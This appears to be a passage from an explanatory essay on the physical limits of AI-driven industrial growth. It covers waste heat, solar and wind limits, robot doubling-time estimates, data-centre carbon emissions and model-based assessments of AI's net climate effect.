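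The same farms, however, were 0.49 °C cooler than their surroundings by day and 0.21 °C cooler at night, because a farm exports part of its energy. Its site cools if the share of sunlight it exports as electricity is larger than the drop in albedo. The exported energy then warms some other place. In the model runs of *Impact of solar panels on global climate* (2016), panels cooled the region around them, but the use of their electricity, mostly in cities, produced enough heat to offset that cooling. Physics Today's *Solar panels affect global climate less than greenhouse gas emissions* (2015) puts the cooling at nearly 2 °C in the deserts and the warming at more than 1 °C in urban areas.

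A calculation that leaves out the exported energy can show cooling where there is warming. Schiereck (2026), in *The Albedo Climate Effect of PV Systems*, a master's thesis at Delft, found that albedo fell by 0.030 on average at 157 solar farms. The thesis also reports that an "effective" albedo rose by 0.050, and concludes from this that the farms cool the climate. That conclusion holds only if the electricity is counted as reflected light. The 0.030 fall is the right figure for the whole planet's heat budget, because the energy in the electricity stays on Earth.

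At today's scale, the albedo effect is a minor drawback. *Net radiative forcing from widespread deployment of photovoltaics* (2009) calculated that panels avoid about 30 times more forcing by replacing fossil fuels than they cause by darkening the ground. That benefit ends once there is no fossil fuel left to replace, so if an economy already running on solar power grew a hundredfold, nothing would offset the heat from the added panels.

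Better panels might remove much of this heat. Silicon cannot use the longest wavelengths of sunlight, which only warm the panel, and Cowern and Ahn propose a mirror-like backing to reflect them. In their idealised model, these panels reflect more light than the ground they cover, which cools the planet while they generate power. The model assumes that the panels convert every usable photon perfectly, so the result shows little more than that such cooling is possible.

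### How much each source could supply

A hundred times today's energy use is 2,000 TW. Proven reserves of coal, oil and gas contain about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> joules, enough to last about eight months at that rate.

Uranium would run out even sooner in ordinary reactors, which split less than 1% of it. The roughly 8 million tonnes that geologists have identified would supply 2,000 TW of heat for about three weeks. Breeder reactors, which turn nearly all the uranium into usable fuel, would make it last ten years. The oceans hold some 4.5 billion tonnes more, at a concentration of about three parts per billion. If industry could extract all of it and burn it in breeders, it would last over 5,000 years.

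The supply of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, would not limit fusion. About one in 6,400 hydrogen atoms in seawater is deuterium, and fusing all of it would supply 2,000 TW for roughly 250 million years. The easiest fusion reaction also needs tritium, which reactors would have to make from lithium, and lithium is much scarcer than deuterium. Reactors that fused only deuterium would not need lithium but would be harder to build.

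The amount of energy that wind can supply has a low physical limit. Axel Kleidon describes the atmosphere as a heat engine that runs on the temperature difference between the tropics and the poles. Stronger winds carry more heat towards the poles, which shrinks the difference that drives them. In *Physical limits of wind energy within the atmosphere* (2020), Kleidon calculates that this engine can generate kinetic energy at an average rate of at most about 1.7 W/m², close to the 2.1 to 2.5 W/m² that observations suggest.

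Turbines can capture only part of that, because they slow the wind they depend on. In Kleidon's model, the air higher up pulls the air near the surface along with a fixed force, which friction with the ground normally balances. If turbines take a share x of this force, the wind slows to √(1 − x) of its original speed, so the power they draw is proportional to x√(1 − x). That power peaks when x is two thirds, which slows the wind to 58% of its original speed. After losses in the turbulent wakes behind them, the turbines then deliver 26% of the energy that surface friction would dissipate without them.

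Kleidon's main estimate for wind is about 0.5 W/m², or 255 TW over the whole Earth. But much of the wind's energy is lost to mixing before it gets near the surface, and the detailed calculation gives only 0.26 W/m² over land and 0.30 W/m² over the sea. At those rates, a planet covered in turbines would produce about 150 TW, seven times today's energy use. Some estimates are far higher because they assume that turbines don't slow the wind. Kleidon cites one in which turbines draw an average of 3.3 W/m² from half of Europe, which is more than the atmosphere generates. Rivers and tides could contribute a few terawatts each at most.

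Sunlight is the only natural flow large enough for a hundredfold increase in energy use. Balbi and Lingam set the upper limit at all the sunlight that arrives, 340 W/m² over the whole surface, or about 173,000 TW. Clouds and air intercept nearly half of that, so around 94,000 TW reaches land and sea. Panels with 20% efficiency could turn this into 19,000 TW of electricity if they covered the whole surface, or 5,500 TW if they covered only the land. Shulman, in *Terrestrial solar energy could eventually support extremely large economies and populations*, suggests that solar power on Earth could yield a thousand times what civilisation uses now. That would take slightly more than the planet's entire surface with present panels, or about a third of it with panels three times as efficient.

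Solar energy also has a price advantage. *Radical Energy Abundance*, an essay by the founder of a company that makes fuel from sunlight and air, puts the potential market for solar electricity and solar fuels at about 430 TW. The founder has an interest in a high estimate, but even a tenth of that would be twice the energy people use today.

### Effects far from the site

Today's solar farms are tiny on this scale. *Rapid solar energy development in deserts* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that those in China's northern deserts grew from almost nothing in 2011 to just over 700 square kilometres in 2023. Estimating the effects of farms thousands of times larger requires climate models.

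Zhengyao Lu of Lund University and colleagues simulated covering a fifth and half of the Sahara with solar panels. Covering a fifth warmed the desert by 1.5 °C and the whole Earth by 0.16 °C, while covering half warmed them by 2.5 °C and 0.39 °C. Lu and Smith explain in *Solar panels in Sahara could boost renewable energy* that the hot, dark surface draws in moist air from the sea, so more rain falls and plants spread, which darkens the desert further. The tropical rain belt shifts north, and the Amazon loses roughly as much rain as the Sahara gains. The model also predicts more cyclones on the coasts of North America and East Asia. It omits Saharan dust, which fertilises the Amazon, so the damage to the forest could be worse than predicted.

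The albedo formula reproduces the global part of this result fairly well. A fifth of the Sahara is about 1.8 million square kilometres. If panels there lower the albedo by 0.3 under 260 W/m² of sunlight, and three quarters of the extra light they absorb would otherwise have escaped to space, they add about 0.2 W/m² averaged over the Earth. At standard climate sensitivity, that means 0.16 °C of warming, and covering half the Sahara gives 0.41 °C. The agreement may be partly luck, since Lu's model includes changes in plants and winds that the formula leaves out.

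Large solar farms could also reduce the output of solar panels thousands of kilometres away. *Large-scale photovoltaic solar farms in the Sahara affect solar power generation potential* (Long, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that Saharan farms would change cloud cover around the world. The available solar power would fall in places such as India, southern Europe and eastern China and rise in Scandinavia and South America, by up to 5% in some seasons.

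Wind farms add no heat to the planet, but they warm the ground beneath them. On a still night the coldest air lies near the surface, and turbines mix it with warmer air from above. *Climatic Impacts of Wind Power* found that generating all US electricity from wind, about 0.5 TW, would warm the surface of the continental United States by 0.24 °C. Physics Today's *The other side of wind power* reports that the same researchers predict a tenth as much warming from solar panels. Averaged over the globe, the warming from wind would be about 65 times smaller than the US figure, an expert told the Science Media Centre.

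Models disagree considerably about how wind and solar farms affect rainfall, and some of the dramatic results come from coarse models. One simulation, in which wind and solar farms across the Sahara more than doubled the rain there, divided the atmosphere into only eight layers. *20% of US electricity from wind will have limited impacts* used a much finer model with realistic wind farms in the eastern United States. In the typical grid cell, seasonal rainfall changed by less than 5 mm out of more than 400 mm. These farms were also far smaller than the Saharan ones, so the result is reassuring about the next few decades but is little evidence of what a hundredfold expansion would do.

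### Growing past a hundredfold

Fusion, breeder reactors running on seawater uranium, power from orbit, and solar panels could each supply 2,000 TW of electricity. The table compares the heat they would add, assuming standard climate sensitivity. Its last column shows how much electricity each could supply if people accepted 1 °C of extra warming, or about 660 TW of added heat.

| Source | Added heat per watt of electricity | Warming from 2,000 TW of electricity | Electricity within 1 °C |
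|---|---|---|---|
| Fission or fusion | 2 to 2.9 W | 6 to 9 °C | 230 to 330 TW |
| Beamed from orbit | 1.25 W | about 4 °C | 530 TW |
| Panels on bright desert | 1.1 W | about 3 °C | 600 TW |
| Panels at sea | 0.04 W | about 0.1 °C | limited by area |

The first row shows more warming than the 3 °C that a hundredfold increase in fuel use would cause, because it measures energy as electricity and adds the heat that power stations lose in generating it. The comparison is slightly unfair to all four sources, since electricity does more useful work than the same amount of fuel. An economy might get a hundred times today's useful energy from 1,000 TW of electricity or less. That would halve the warming, but fission and fusion would still cause 3 to 4 °C.

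Bright desert would run out before solar output reached 2,000 TW. At 50 W/m² of electricity, that output would take 40 million square kilometres of panels, more than four times the area of the Sahara and over a quarter of all land. Most of the panels would have to stand on darker ground, where they would add less heat but compete with farms and forests.

At sea, the same output would take a little over 50 million square kilometres of panels, about a seventh of the ocean. The added heat would hardly matter, but panels on that scale would reduce ocean evaporation, which supplies most of the world's rain, and block light from the plankton beneath them. They would also have to withstand salt and storms, and operators would have to store the power or transmit it to where machines use it. Supplying about a thousand times today's energy use would take enough 20% efficient panels to cover the whole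 planet. Beyond that, unless panels improve, any additional power would have to come from fuel or from orbit, and all of it would add heat to the planet.

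## How soon automated industry could reach the limit

A thousandfold rise in energy use takes ten doublings, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. Five doublings from today's 20 TW lead to 640 TW. If fuel or fusion supplied all of it, the waste heat would cause nearly 1 °C of extra warming. About four more doublings, or slightly more than nine in total, lead to 12,000 TW, the threshold for a runaway greenhouse in the climate model of Leconte and colleagues.

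The time needed to reach the limit depends on how quickly energy demand doubles. Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026) reports that electricity demand grew by 3% in 2025, about 2.3 times as fast as total energy demand. Total energy demand therefore grew by about 1.3%, and at that rate it doubles in 54 years. The fastest doubling on record took about 18 years, from 1960 to 1978.

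| Doubling time | 1 °C of extra warming (33 times today's energy use) | Runaway threshold (600 times) | A thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 years (growth rate of 2025) | 270 years | 500 years | 540 years |
| 18 years (fastest on record) | 90 years | 170 years | 180 years |
| 1 year | 5 years | 9 years | 10 years |
| 3 months | 15 months | 28 months | 30 months |

The table shows when industry would release enough heat to cause the warming, but the ocean would delay the warming itself. If energy use doubled every year, the surface would have warmed by less than 0.2 °C when industry used up the 1 °C allowance, and by only about 3 °C when it crossed the runaway threshold. Energy statistics would therefore give much earlier warning than temperature measurements.

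### Robots that build robots

People who expect yearly doublings think machines will eventually do all the work of making more machines. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought call this an industrial explosion and described three stages of it in 2025.

The expansion would start with AI directing human workers. Davidson and Hadshar guess that good instructions could double the output of the average manual worker, that better management could triple the output of firms, and that people who had lost office jobs could double the manual workforce. Together these changes would increase physical production roughly tenfold. If energy use rose in proportion, waste heat would reach 0.4 W/m² before robots had replaced any workers. This gain would happen only once, because there is a limit to how hard people can work.

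In the next stage, robots take over all physical work, including building more robots, so production can keep doubling without more people. The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines do the building. Small things generally copy themselves faster than large ones. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, and Davidson and Hadshar use these doubling times as a rough guide to how fast machines might eventually multiply.

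Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time of the robot stage in two ways, and both give about a year. The first compares what factories produce with what they cost. US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings, so it would take about two years to produce as much value as that equipment and those buildings are worth. They think skilled AI management could make this two to four times faster. The second method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would earn back the cost of building it. The simplest version gives five months. Correcting for its omissions lengthens this to one or two years, and cheaper design and management bring it back to a year or less. Davidson and Hadshar trust the second method less, and at one point they loosen the overall estimate to "a few years". Both methods use today's prices, which would change a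 great deal in an economy that no longer paid for labour.

Doublings could also speed up, because industries usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar expect the robot population's growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in its size. Fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots existed when they wrote, which leaves room for about thirty doublings. Under their middle estimate, that many doublings would cut the doubling time to a few hours.

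That is probably much too fast. The robots would need mines, smelters and power stations, which the world already builds in huge numbers, so experience in building them has far fewer doublings left. If industry as a whole sped up at the middle rate over ten doublings, its doubling time would fall about tenfold, from a year to five weeks. Davidson and Hadshar accept that slower learning in other kinds of equipment could slow the growth in robots.

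### A hundred trillion robots

Davidson and Hadshar expect energy to limit the number of robots before raw materials do. The human body runs on about 100 watts. If robots became as efficient and used 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, there would be enough power for 10<sup>14</sup> of them, or about 12,000 for every person alive.

These robots would use 10,000 TW, which is 20 W/m² over the whole Earth. If fusion powered them instead of sunlight, losses at the power stations would raise the heat released to 39 to 57 W/m², well past the runaway threshold of about 24 W/m². This excludes heat from the mines, factories and computers the robots would need. Fusion could power only about 2 to 3 trillion robots, or roughly 300 to 400 per person, without causing more than 1 °C of extra warming.

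In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Shulman suggests a similar scale, with machines harvesting perhaps 5 to 10% of the Earth's sunlight, or about a million watts per person. For each person, that could run 10,000 robots of human size or 50,000 computers that each use as much power as a human brain. The economy might double every few months, so it would reach that scale quickly. Waste heat would then be the hardest limit to engineer around, because manufacturers can replace a scarce metal with a common one, but the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it to space.

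Shulman's argument is strongest for fusion, because an economy that ran on solar panels floating at sea would run out of room before its heat became intolerable. Panels powering all 10<sup>14</sup> robots would add less than 1 W/m² of heat, but at 20% efficiency they would cover about three quarters of the ocean.

### How fast US industry could copy itself

Davidson and Hadshar treat manufacturing as a single factory. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts, instead traces the supply chains between industries. Its author, who writes as djbinder, is a researcher at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder.

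The calculation uses US government tables for 398 sectors, which record what each buys from all the others. If nobody consumes anything and every sector grows at the same rate g, then

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x is the list of what each sector produces in a year. A gives the materials and services that each unit of output uses up, D the equipment that wears out, and B the equipment and buildings that a sector needs for each unit of yearly output. Only one value of g lets all the sectors grow together, and it is the fastest growth the economy can sustain. The doubling time is 0.69 divided by g.

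With free labour and factories running as they do now, the growth rate g is 0.61 a year, and the economy doubles in 1.1 years. djbinder then makes the model more realistic. In the revised version, factories run day and night, but the economy has to build the robots and computers that replace its workers. Mines need twice as much equipment because they dig into poorer ores, and new buildings take time to finish. These changes partly cancel out, giving a doubling time between nine months and 1.2 years. If people consume a bit less than half of what the economy makes, the doubling time is 1.2 to 2.2 years.

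None of this assumes any new technology beyond what is needed to replace workers. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* looks for faster growth from existing or older methods, such as copying the most productive factories and building cheap equipment that wears out quickly.

Today's economy could not immediately grow at these rates, because it makes too many consumer goods and services and too few machines. In Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, djbinder estimates that the first doubling would take about five years if the US put all its present investment in physical capital, 13% of national income, into automated industry. With only 0.1% of national income, it would take about twelve years. The difference is small because the automated part grows exponentially and soon outgrows the rest of the economy.

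At djbinder's various rates, nine more doublings would complete a thousandfold rise in output between 12 and 32 years after full automation. Energy use might rise faster than output, because machinery and basic metals use a lot of energy, and in the fastest-growing economy their shares of output are 16 and 11 times what they are today.

### Energy payback time

Power could be scarce in such an economy, because building power stations takes energy. The energy payback time of a power system is how long it must run to produce the energy that went into making it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and produces 10 MJ a day, its payback time is ten days. Even if all its output went into making more panels, the supply of power could not grow by more than a tenth a day. In general,

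growth rate ≤ 1 ÷ energy payback time

Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* reports payback times of around a year for present power systems. Solar power has a longer payback time in djbinder's model, at 1.6 years once the whole supply chain is included, the slowest of any sector. Without the equipment that only human workers need, an economy could double in about seven months on fossil fuels, but would take 17 months on solar power. Fossil fuels would not last long enough for this advantage to matter much. By djbinder's estimate, building an economy four times as large would use up most of the oil.

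Equipment designed for fast industrial growth could return the energy used to build it far sooner. Solar panels now last about 25 years, and most of their mass protects them from the weather. djbinder proposes panels that last one year, with a very thin layer of perovskite, a crystalline material that absorbs light well. The proposed system also includes batteries for the night and power lines that carry the electricity 1,000 km. Building it takes 0.90 MJ for each watt it supplies, including 0.57 MJ for wiring and electronics, 0.17 MJ for storage and 0.15 MJ for the panel. The system would return that energy in 900,000 seconds, or about ten days. It would take about three days if industry could make every material with the least energy that thermodynamics allows.

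The factories that build the system also take energy, and in a fast-growing economy most of them are too new to have paid it back. Faster growth therefore makes each new panel more expensive in energy. With g as the growth rate per day, djbinder puts the payback time at 10.4 + 154g days. The fastest possible growth then satisfies

g × (10.4 + 154g) = 1

which gives g = 0.054, or a doubling every 13 days. Delays in production and construction raise this to 16 days. With factories as heavily equipped as today's, the 13 days would become 32.

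Even if the power system can double in weeks, the whole economy may take longer. The calculation leaves out most of what would use the power, including robots, vehicles and computer chips. Their supply chains are long and hard to analyse from basic physics, and djbinder thinks they could well be slower to double. Earlier in the same analysis, djbinder made energy free but left the other industries unchanged, and the economy still took more than five months to double because it had to make machine tools and steel. Doubling in several months therefore has better support than doubling in weeks. Nobody has built the proposed power system, and manufacturers do not yet mass-produce the perovskite panels it needs.

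Material shortages would force design changes but would not stop the expansion early. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at around 100 TW, although djbinder thinks seawater could supply the iodine and other panels could do without caesium. Tin would run short near 1,000 TW, and copper only after panels covered much of the land. These figures are for building the system once. If panels last a year, industry would have to recycle nearly all of their scarce elements to keep replacing them.

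Solar power would reach the heat limit at about the same scale at which tin would run short. Panels on ordinary farmland or grassland add about 0.6 watts of heat per watt of electricity, so they could supply about 1,100 TW before they used up the 1 °C allowance. If they covered all land and supplied 6,000 TW, they would add about 7 W/m² of heat. If capacity doubled every ten days, growing from 1,100 TW to 6,000 TW would take less than a month.

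### What could slow growth down

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) ask whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now. They weigh nine counterarguments, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the pace of automation, and reach only a tentative verdict. Growth at that rate, roughly 30% a year, would double the economy every 2.6 years and multiply it a thousandfold in 26.

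Data centres show that bottlenecks can persist even when there is plenty of money. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025 and will probably invest 75% more in 2026. Yet they are still waiting for grid connections, and orders for gas turbines have jumped by 70%. A shortage of the memory that AI chips need will probably last at least until the end of 2027. Local opposition is growing, and the companies can no longer pay for all the construction themselves. The IEA concludes that these bottlenecks have made very fast growth less likely over the next few years. But people still build the turbines and staff the chip plants, so the shortages are weaker evidence about an economy in which robots could do both.

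Construction takes time even for robots, since concrete has to set and furnaces have to warm up slowly. Tesla's Shanghai factory took 168 days to build, as djbinder points out, but most factories take one or two years. In the model, the doubling time rises from about 11 months to 17 if buildings open an average of two years after their materials are used. Slow construction would therefore delay reaching the heat limit by years rather than centuries.

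Permits could cause longer delays, because a government can refuse one indefinitely. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Shulman agrees that cities such as New York and San Francisco have made building very expensive by restricting it, but he expects some countries to allow what others forbid. If the United States held back, the United Arab Emirates could let robots build there and multiply its income a hundredfold. Rivals would then feel pressure to follow, partly for military reasons. This is plausible, but it assumes that countries with strict rules would tolerate such a country and keep selling it minerals and machines. They would have a reason to interfere, because its waste heat would warm them too.

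It is also unclear who would buy everything the machines made. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that robots would push down wages while industry's demand for energy and raw materials pushed up prices, so ordinary people could not afford the products. Shulman answers that governments already redistribute a large share of income, and that the same share of a much larger economy would make everyone rich.

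People might still not want that much energy. A thousandfold rise would give each person about 2.4 million watts, enough to keep a mid-sized private jet in the air for about six hours a day. Demand that high would probably have to come from computing, spaceflight, armies or owners who wanted more machines. The same reader pointed out that such growth is technically possible but a much more specific scenario than ordinary economic growth speeding up. Competition could bring it about even if nobody enjoyed the output. In an example of djbinder's, two equal countries could each grow at a rate of 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, but only one does so, while the other consumes half its output. After two years the full reinvestor produces about twice as much as its rival, which might frighten the rival into consuming less.

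### The dispute over a thousandfold rise

In an online debate, one sceptic put the chance of a thousandfold rise in energy use within 10 to 20 years at less than 0.1%. The sceptic argued that world energy use had grown only tenfold in the past century, that a large power station takes five to ten years to build, and that known fuel reserves would run out very quickly at a thousand times today's consumption. An opponent agreed that nothing like today's industry could grow so fast, but said that a million superhuman AI systems in charge of an obedient country might design an economy unlike today's.

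The fuel argument works against coal, gas and ordinary nuclear reactors, but not against sunlight. The time it takes to build one power station does not determine how soon industry could reach the limit either, because a larger workforce can build many at once, as the sceptic accepted. The historical record is the better argument, but it is hard to know how much it should count because no past economy could manufacture its own workers.

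Another participant doubted that intelligence would help much with physical work, arguing that even with complete blueprints for an atomic bomb, the Manhattan Project would have needed about four years because people had to build the factories first. In support of faster growth, someone else pointed out that a population of fruit flies can double in two days. Neither example is very close to automated industry. The Manhattan Project had to build new kinds of factory, whereas most industrial doublings would copy existing ones. Fruit flies reproduce without having to do industrial work such as smelting steel. djbinder makes the same objection to comparisons with algae, which can double in hours but cannot generate electricity or send energy over long distances.

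Much of the disagreement is about how complete automation would be. Suppose machines did 99% of the work and only people could do the remaining 1%. If everyone who now works moved into those jobs, production could grow about a hundredfold before the supply of workers limited it. A thousandfold rise would need machines to do 99.9%. Sceptics tend to assume that some tasks will still need people, while djbinder and Shulman assume that none will. djbinder argues that economists who expect AI to add only a few percentage points to growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen. They may be right, but this is a prediction about technology, and they cannot make it from economics alone.

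The two sides also picture different kinds of growth. The IEA estimates that an economic boost from AI would raise world energy demand by only 1 to 4% in 2035, because most of the extra growth would be in knowledge-based services in rich countries, which use relatively little energy. That is a reasonable forecast for AI that makes office workers more productive. An economy of robots making steel and machinery would use far more energy, and studies of AI in office work cannot rule out that kind of growth.

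Even if robots could do everything, the speed of industrial growth would depend on what their owners and governments chose. Industry would double fastest if all output were reinvested, and every dividend, tax or refused permit would lengthen the doubling time.

### Where data centres stand now

The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA. That is an average of 0.055 TW, or about 0.0001 W/m² over the Earth's surface, and it includes ordinary internet services as well as AI. Data centres used 1.7% of the world's electricity that year, which totalled 28,600 terawatt-hours according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026).

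| Level that data centres would have to reach | Power | Doublings from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All present human energy use | 20 TW | 8.5 |
| Heat allowance for 1 °C of extra warming | 660 TW | 13.5 |
| Runaway threshold | 12,000 TW | 17.7 |
| A thousand times present energy use | 20,000 TW | 18.5 |

The table counts only the electricity that data centres use. Heat lost at fuel-burning or nuclear power stations would bring the two heat limits one or one and a half doublings closer.

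At the 17% growth rate of 2025, the electricity use of data centres would double every 4.4 years and reach 660 TW in about 60 years. The IEA expects slightly slower growth, to 950 terawatt-hours in 2030. *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (Euronews, 2026) reports a newer IEA projection of roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours. In both projections, electricity use doubles in about five years. The electricity use of data centres built for AI is growing much faster, by 50% in 2025, and would double every 20 months at that rate.

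Data centres could grow quickly for years without an industrial explosion, as long as people still had to build them. A better early sign of an explosion would be a fall in the time it takes the number of robots to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the most recent doubling took six years.

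## Carbon, oceans, ozone and land: damage that comes before the heat

Burning a tonne of typical coal releases about 25 billion joules of heat and about 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which then heats the planet far more than the fire did. Each extra part per million of carbon dioxide in the air weighs 7.8 billion tonnes and adds a forcing of about 0.013 W/m², so each tonne holds back about 870 watts over the whole Earth. The carbon dioxide from a tonne of coal therefore holds back about 2,100 watts at first, and within five months it has trapped as much heat as the fire gave off. Plants and the sea gradually absorb more than half of the carbon dioxide, but over a century it still traps about 3.5 × 10<sup>12</sup> joules, or 140 times the heat of the fire. For natural gas the ratio is about 80.

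An industrial explosion that ran on fossil fuel would do most of its damage through carbon emissions. Burning all the proven reserves of coal, oil and gas would release around 3,300 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. At the usual estimate of 0.45 °C per thousand billion tonnes, that would add about 1.5 °C to the 1.4 °C of warming so far. The heat from burning them would warm the climate system by less than 0.3 °C, even if none of it escaped to space. Fast-growing industry would soon use up these reserves and have to switch to sunlight or nuclear fuel, but much of the carbon dioxide would stay in the air for centuries.

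### The emissions of data centres

In November 2026 a team at Harvard published estimates of the electricity use and carbon emissions of 403 of the largest data centres in the United States. Operators rarely disclose where these sites are or how much power they draw, so the team compiled its own list and checked every building against satellite images (Dominici, 2026, *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI*). The researchers then modelled each site's electricity use between May 2024 and April 2025 under several assumptions about how heavily the machines were used, and assigned emissions according to the mix of power plants on the regional grid.

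The sites used between 68 and 99 terawatt-hours of electricity and caused about 25.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide (range 21 to 31 million). That is about as much as Denmark emits, but only about 0.07% of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. The last peer-reviewed estimate, based on 2018 data, was 10.5 million tonnes. Fossil fuels supplied 54% of the electricity, and sites in Wyoming caused over twice as much carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour as sites in Oregon. WGAU's *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (2026) gives a central figure of 82 terawatt-hours and quotes outside experts who found the modelling reasonable, given how little companies disclose. Over a century, that year's carbon dioxide will trap about 125 times as much heat as the machines gave off.

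The Harvard method probably understates the effect of building more data centres. It assigns each site the average emissions of its grid, but when demand rises, grid operators usually run gas and coal plants harder because wind and solar farms are already producing all they can. The economists Filomena and Gancia studied the United States from 2002 to 2022 and found that power generation became more carbon-intensive where AI spread. Regional averages also miss the gas turbines that some companies install on site. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) includes these turbines and combines documented building plans with projections for each grid. On-site gas lets companies open data centres sooner, but it adds emissions that a cleaner grid cannot reduce.

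In the newest official projection, *World Energy Outlook 2026*, the IEA expects data centres' CO₂ emissions to rise by 70% by 2030 while their electricity use roughly doubles (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). Emissions would rise more slowly than electricity use because grids are getting cleaner. WABE's *UN calculates nation-sized environmental footprints for AI and data centers* reports a more pessimistic estimate from United Nations University researchers, who put the emissions at 189 million tonnes in 2025 and expect them to double in four years.

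Official forecasts can be badly wrong. Bambridge (2026) reports in *UK quietly increases AI emissions forecast 100-fold* that the British government now thinks AI could cause up to 123 million tonnes of emissions between 2025 and 2035. In July 2025 it had forecast at most 0.142 million tonnes for 2035 alone. The annual average of the new forecast is about 80 times that figure.

Most of these estimates leave out hardware manufacturing. Allianz's *Code, carbon, kilowatts* includes it, along with construction, and puts the total at 286 million tonnes for 2025, 57% more than the IEA's estimate. Manufacturing and construction account for 23% of that total. Allianz Trade, the group's credit insurer, expects this share to approach half by 2030 if power grids become much cleaner.

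Company reports already show the shift. Google's operational emissions fell by 2% while its supply-chain emissions rose by 25%, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Amazon emitted 16% more in 2025 than in 2024, and Bisnow's *Data Center Owners Set Ambitious Climate Targets. Emissions Are Skyrocketing Instead* attributes most of the increase to building data centres.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Recent emissions (million tonnes of CO₂) | Projection |
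|---|---|---|---|
| WABE | Electricity for all data centres | 189 in 2025 | Double in four years |
| Allianz and Allianz Trade | All data centres, with manufacturing and construction | 286 in 2025 | 329 in 2030 if grids become clean quickly |

The most alarming projection comes from Wim Vanderbauwhede, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow. *Estimating the growth in emissions from AI data centres* (Vanderbauwhede, 2026) takes growth scenarios from the IEA and the consultancy McKinsey and adds the emissions from manufacturing servers, which change as the hardware changes. In the worst case, AI data centres could use up the entire global carbon dioxide budget for 2040, with manufacturing and operation contributing about equally. Vanderbauwhede blames hype in a shorter version, *The growth the AI industry wants is disastrous for climate change*, arguing that companies build ahead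 of demand and power producers keep old fossil plants open to serve them. But if the demand is mostly hype, the worst case is unlikely, because investors will not pay for fifteen years of data centres that nobody uses. The worst case is best read as an estimate of emissions if the industry grows as much as it wants with today's kind of power supply.

Better chip design will not eliminate manufacturing emissions on its own. In *Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs*, Watson, Singh and colleagues (2026) modelled an AI processor with twice the computing units and memory. Manufacturing emissions rose by 141% when the parts were laid side by side and by 89% when they were stacked. Even stacking saves only about 5% per unit of computing, and industry growth would cancel that saving within months.

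### Savings elsewhere in the economy

Data centres cause less than 1% of the world's emissions, so AI would more than offset them if it made the other 99% even slightly cleaner. In 2025 the IEA estimated that wide use of existing AI applications could save about 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2035, several times what data centres emit, but it said such wide use was not yet guaranteed. Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, estimates that pollution from US data centres causes about $25 billion in damage a year and says AI's share is small compared with the potential productivity gains. That may be right for the country as a whole, but the damage is concentrated in a few places, with 30% of it in Texas and Virginia.

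*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 80% of studies describe AI's effect on the environment as positive. But most of those studies examine how AI could solve one problem and ignore its effect on the whole economy. If AI makes a factory more efficient, the owner usually produces more, which economists call the rebound effect. *The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, 2026), a campaign report, accuses technology companies of greenwashing and distinguishes generative AI from older kinds. The distinction matters because the software that balances a power grid can be small, while chatbots and AI agents need much larger data centres.

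*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) adds AI to DICE, a standard model of the economy and the climate, to estimate the effect on the whole economy. In one version, AI affects growth about as much as earlier computers did. In the other, it resembles a new industrial revolution, and income per person is growing by 4.1% a year in 2100. Both versions assume weak climate policy, with a carbon price that starts at $6 a tonne.

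| Emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes a year) | AI like earlier computers | AI like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 61.8 | 61.8 |
| Added by computing | 9.9 | 40.4 |
| Added by a larger economy | 12.8 | 21.2 |
| Saved by using AI (implied) | about 8 | about 12 |
| Total | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Extra warming by 2100 | 0.1 °C | 0.8 °C |

To break even, AI would have to cut the carbon emitted per unit of output by about 28% in the first version and 90% in the second. Ye and colleagues consider the second unrealistic. Their model has no separate energy sector, so it leaves out the main way an optimist would expect AI to help, which is by making solar power cheap enough to displace coal. Climate costs cancel a fifth to a quarter of AI's economic gains under weak policy, compared with 1 to 4% under the best carbon tax.

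Cheaper solar power may not be enough to cut emissions if AI also makes oil and gas cheaper to extract. *AI Productivity Gains Could Raise Emissions Across Energy-Intensive Manufacturing* (Chandrashekar, 2026) reports on a model in which AI helps both fossil and renewable energy, and yearly emissions rise by 0.5 to 1.8 billion tonnes. Renewable energy would have to gain four to five times as much productivity as fossil fuel for emissions to stay level. Filomena and Gancia's US evidence also points towards higher emissions, because local AI growth increased economic activity and energy use. Emissions savings are physically possible, but the evidence so far is stronger for an increase.

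### Seven of nine boundaries

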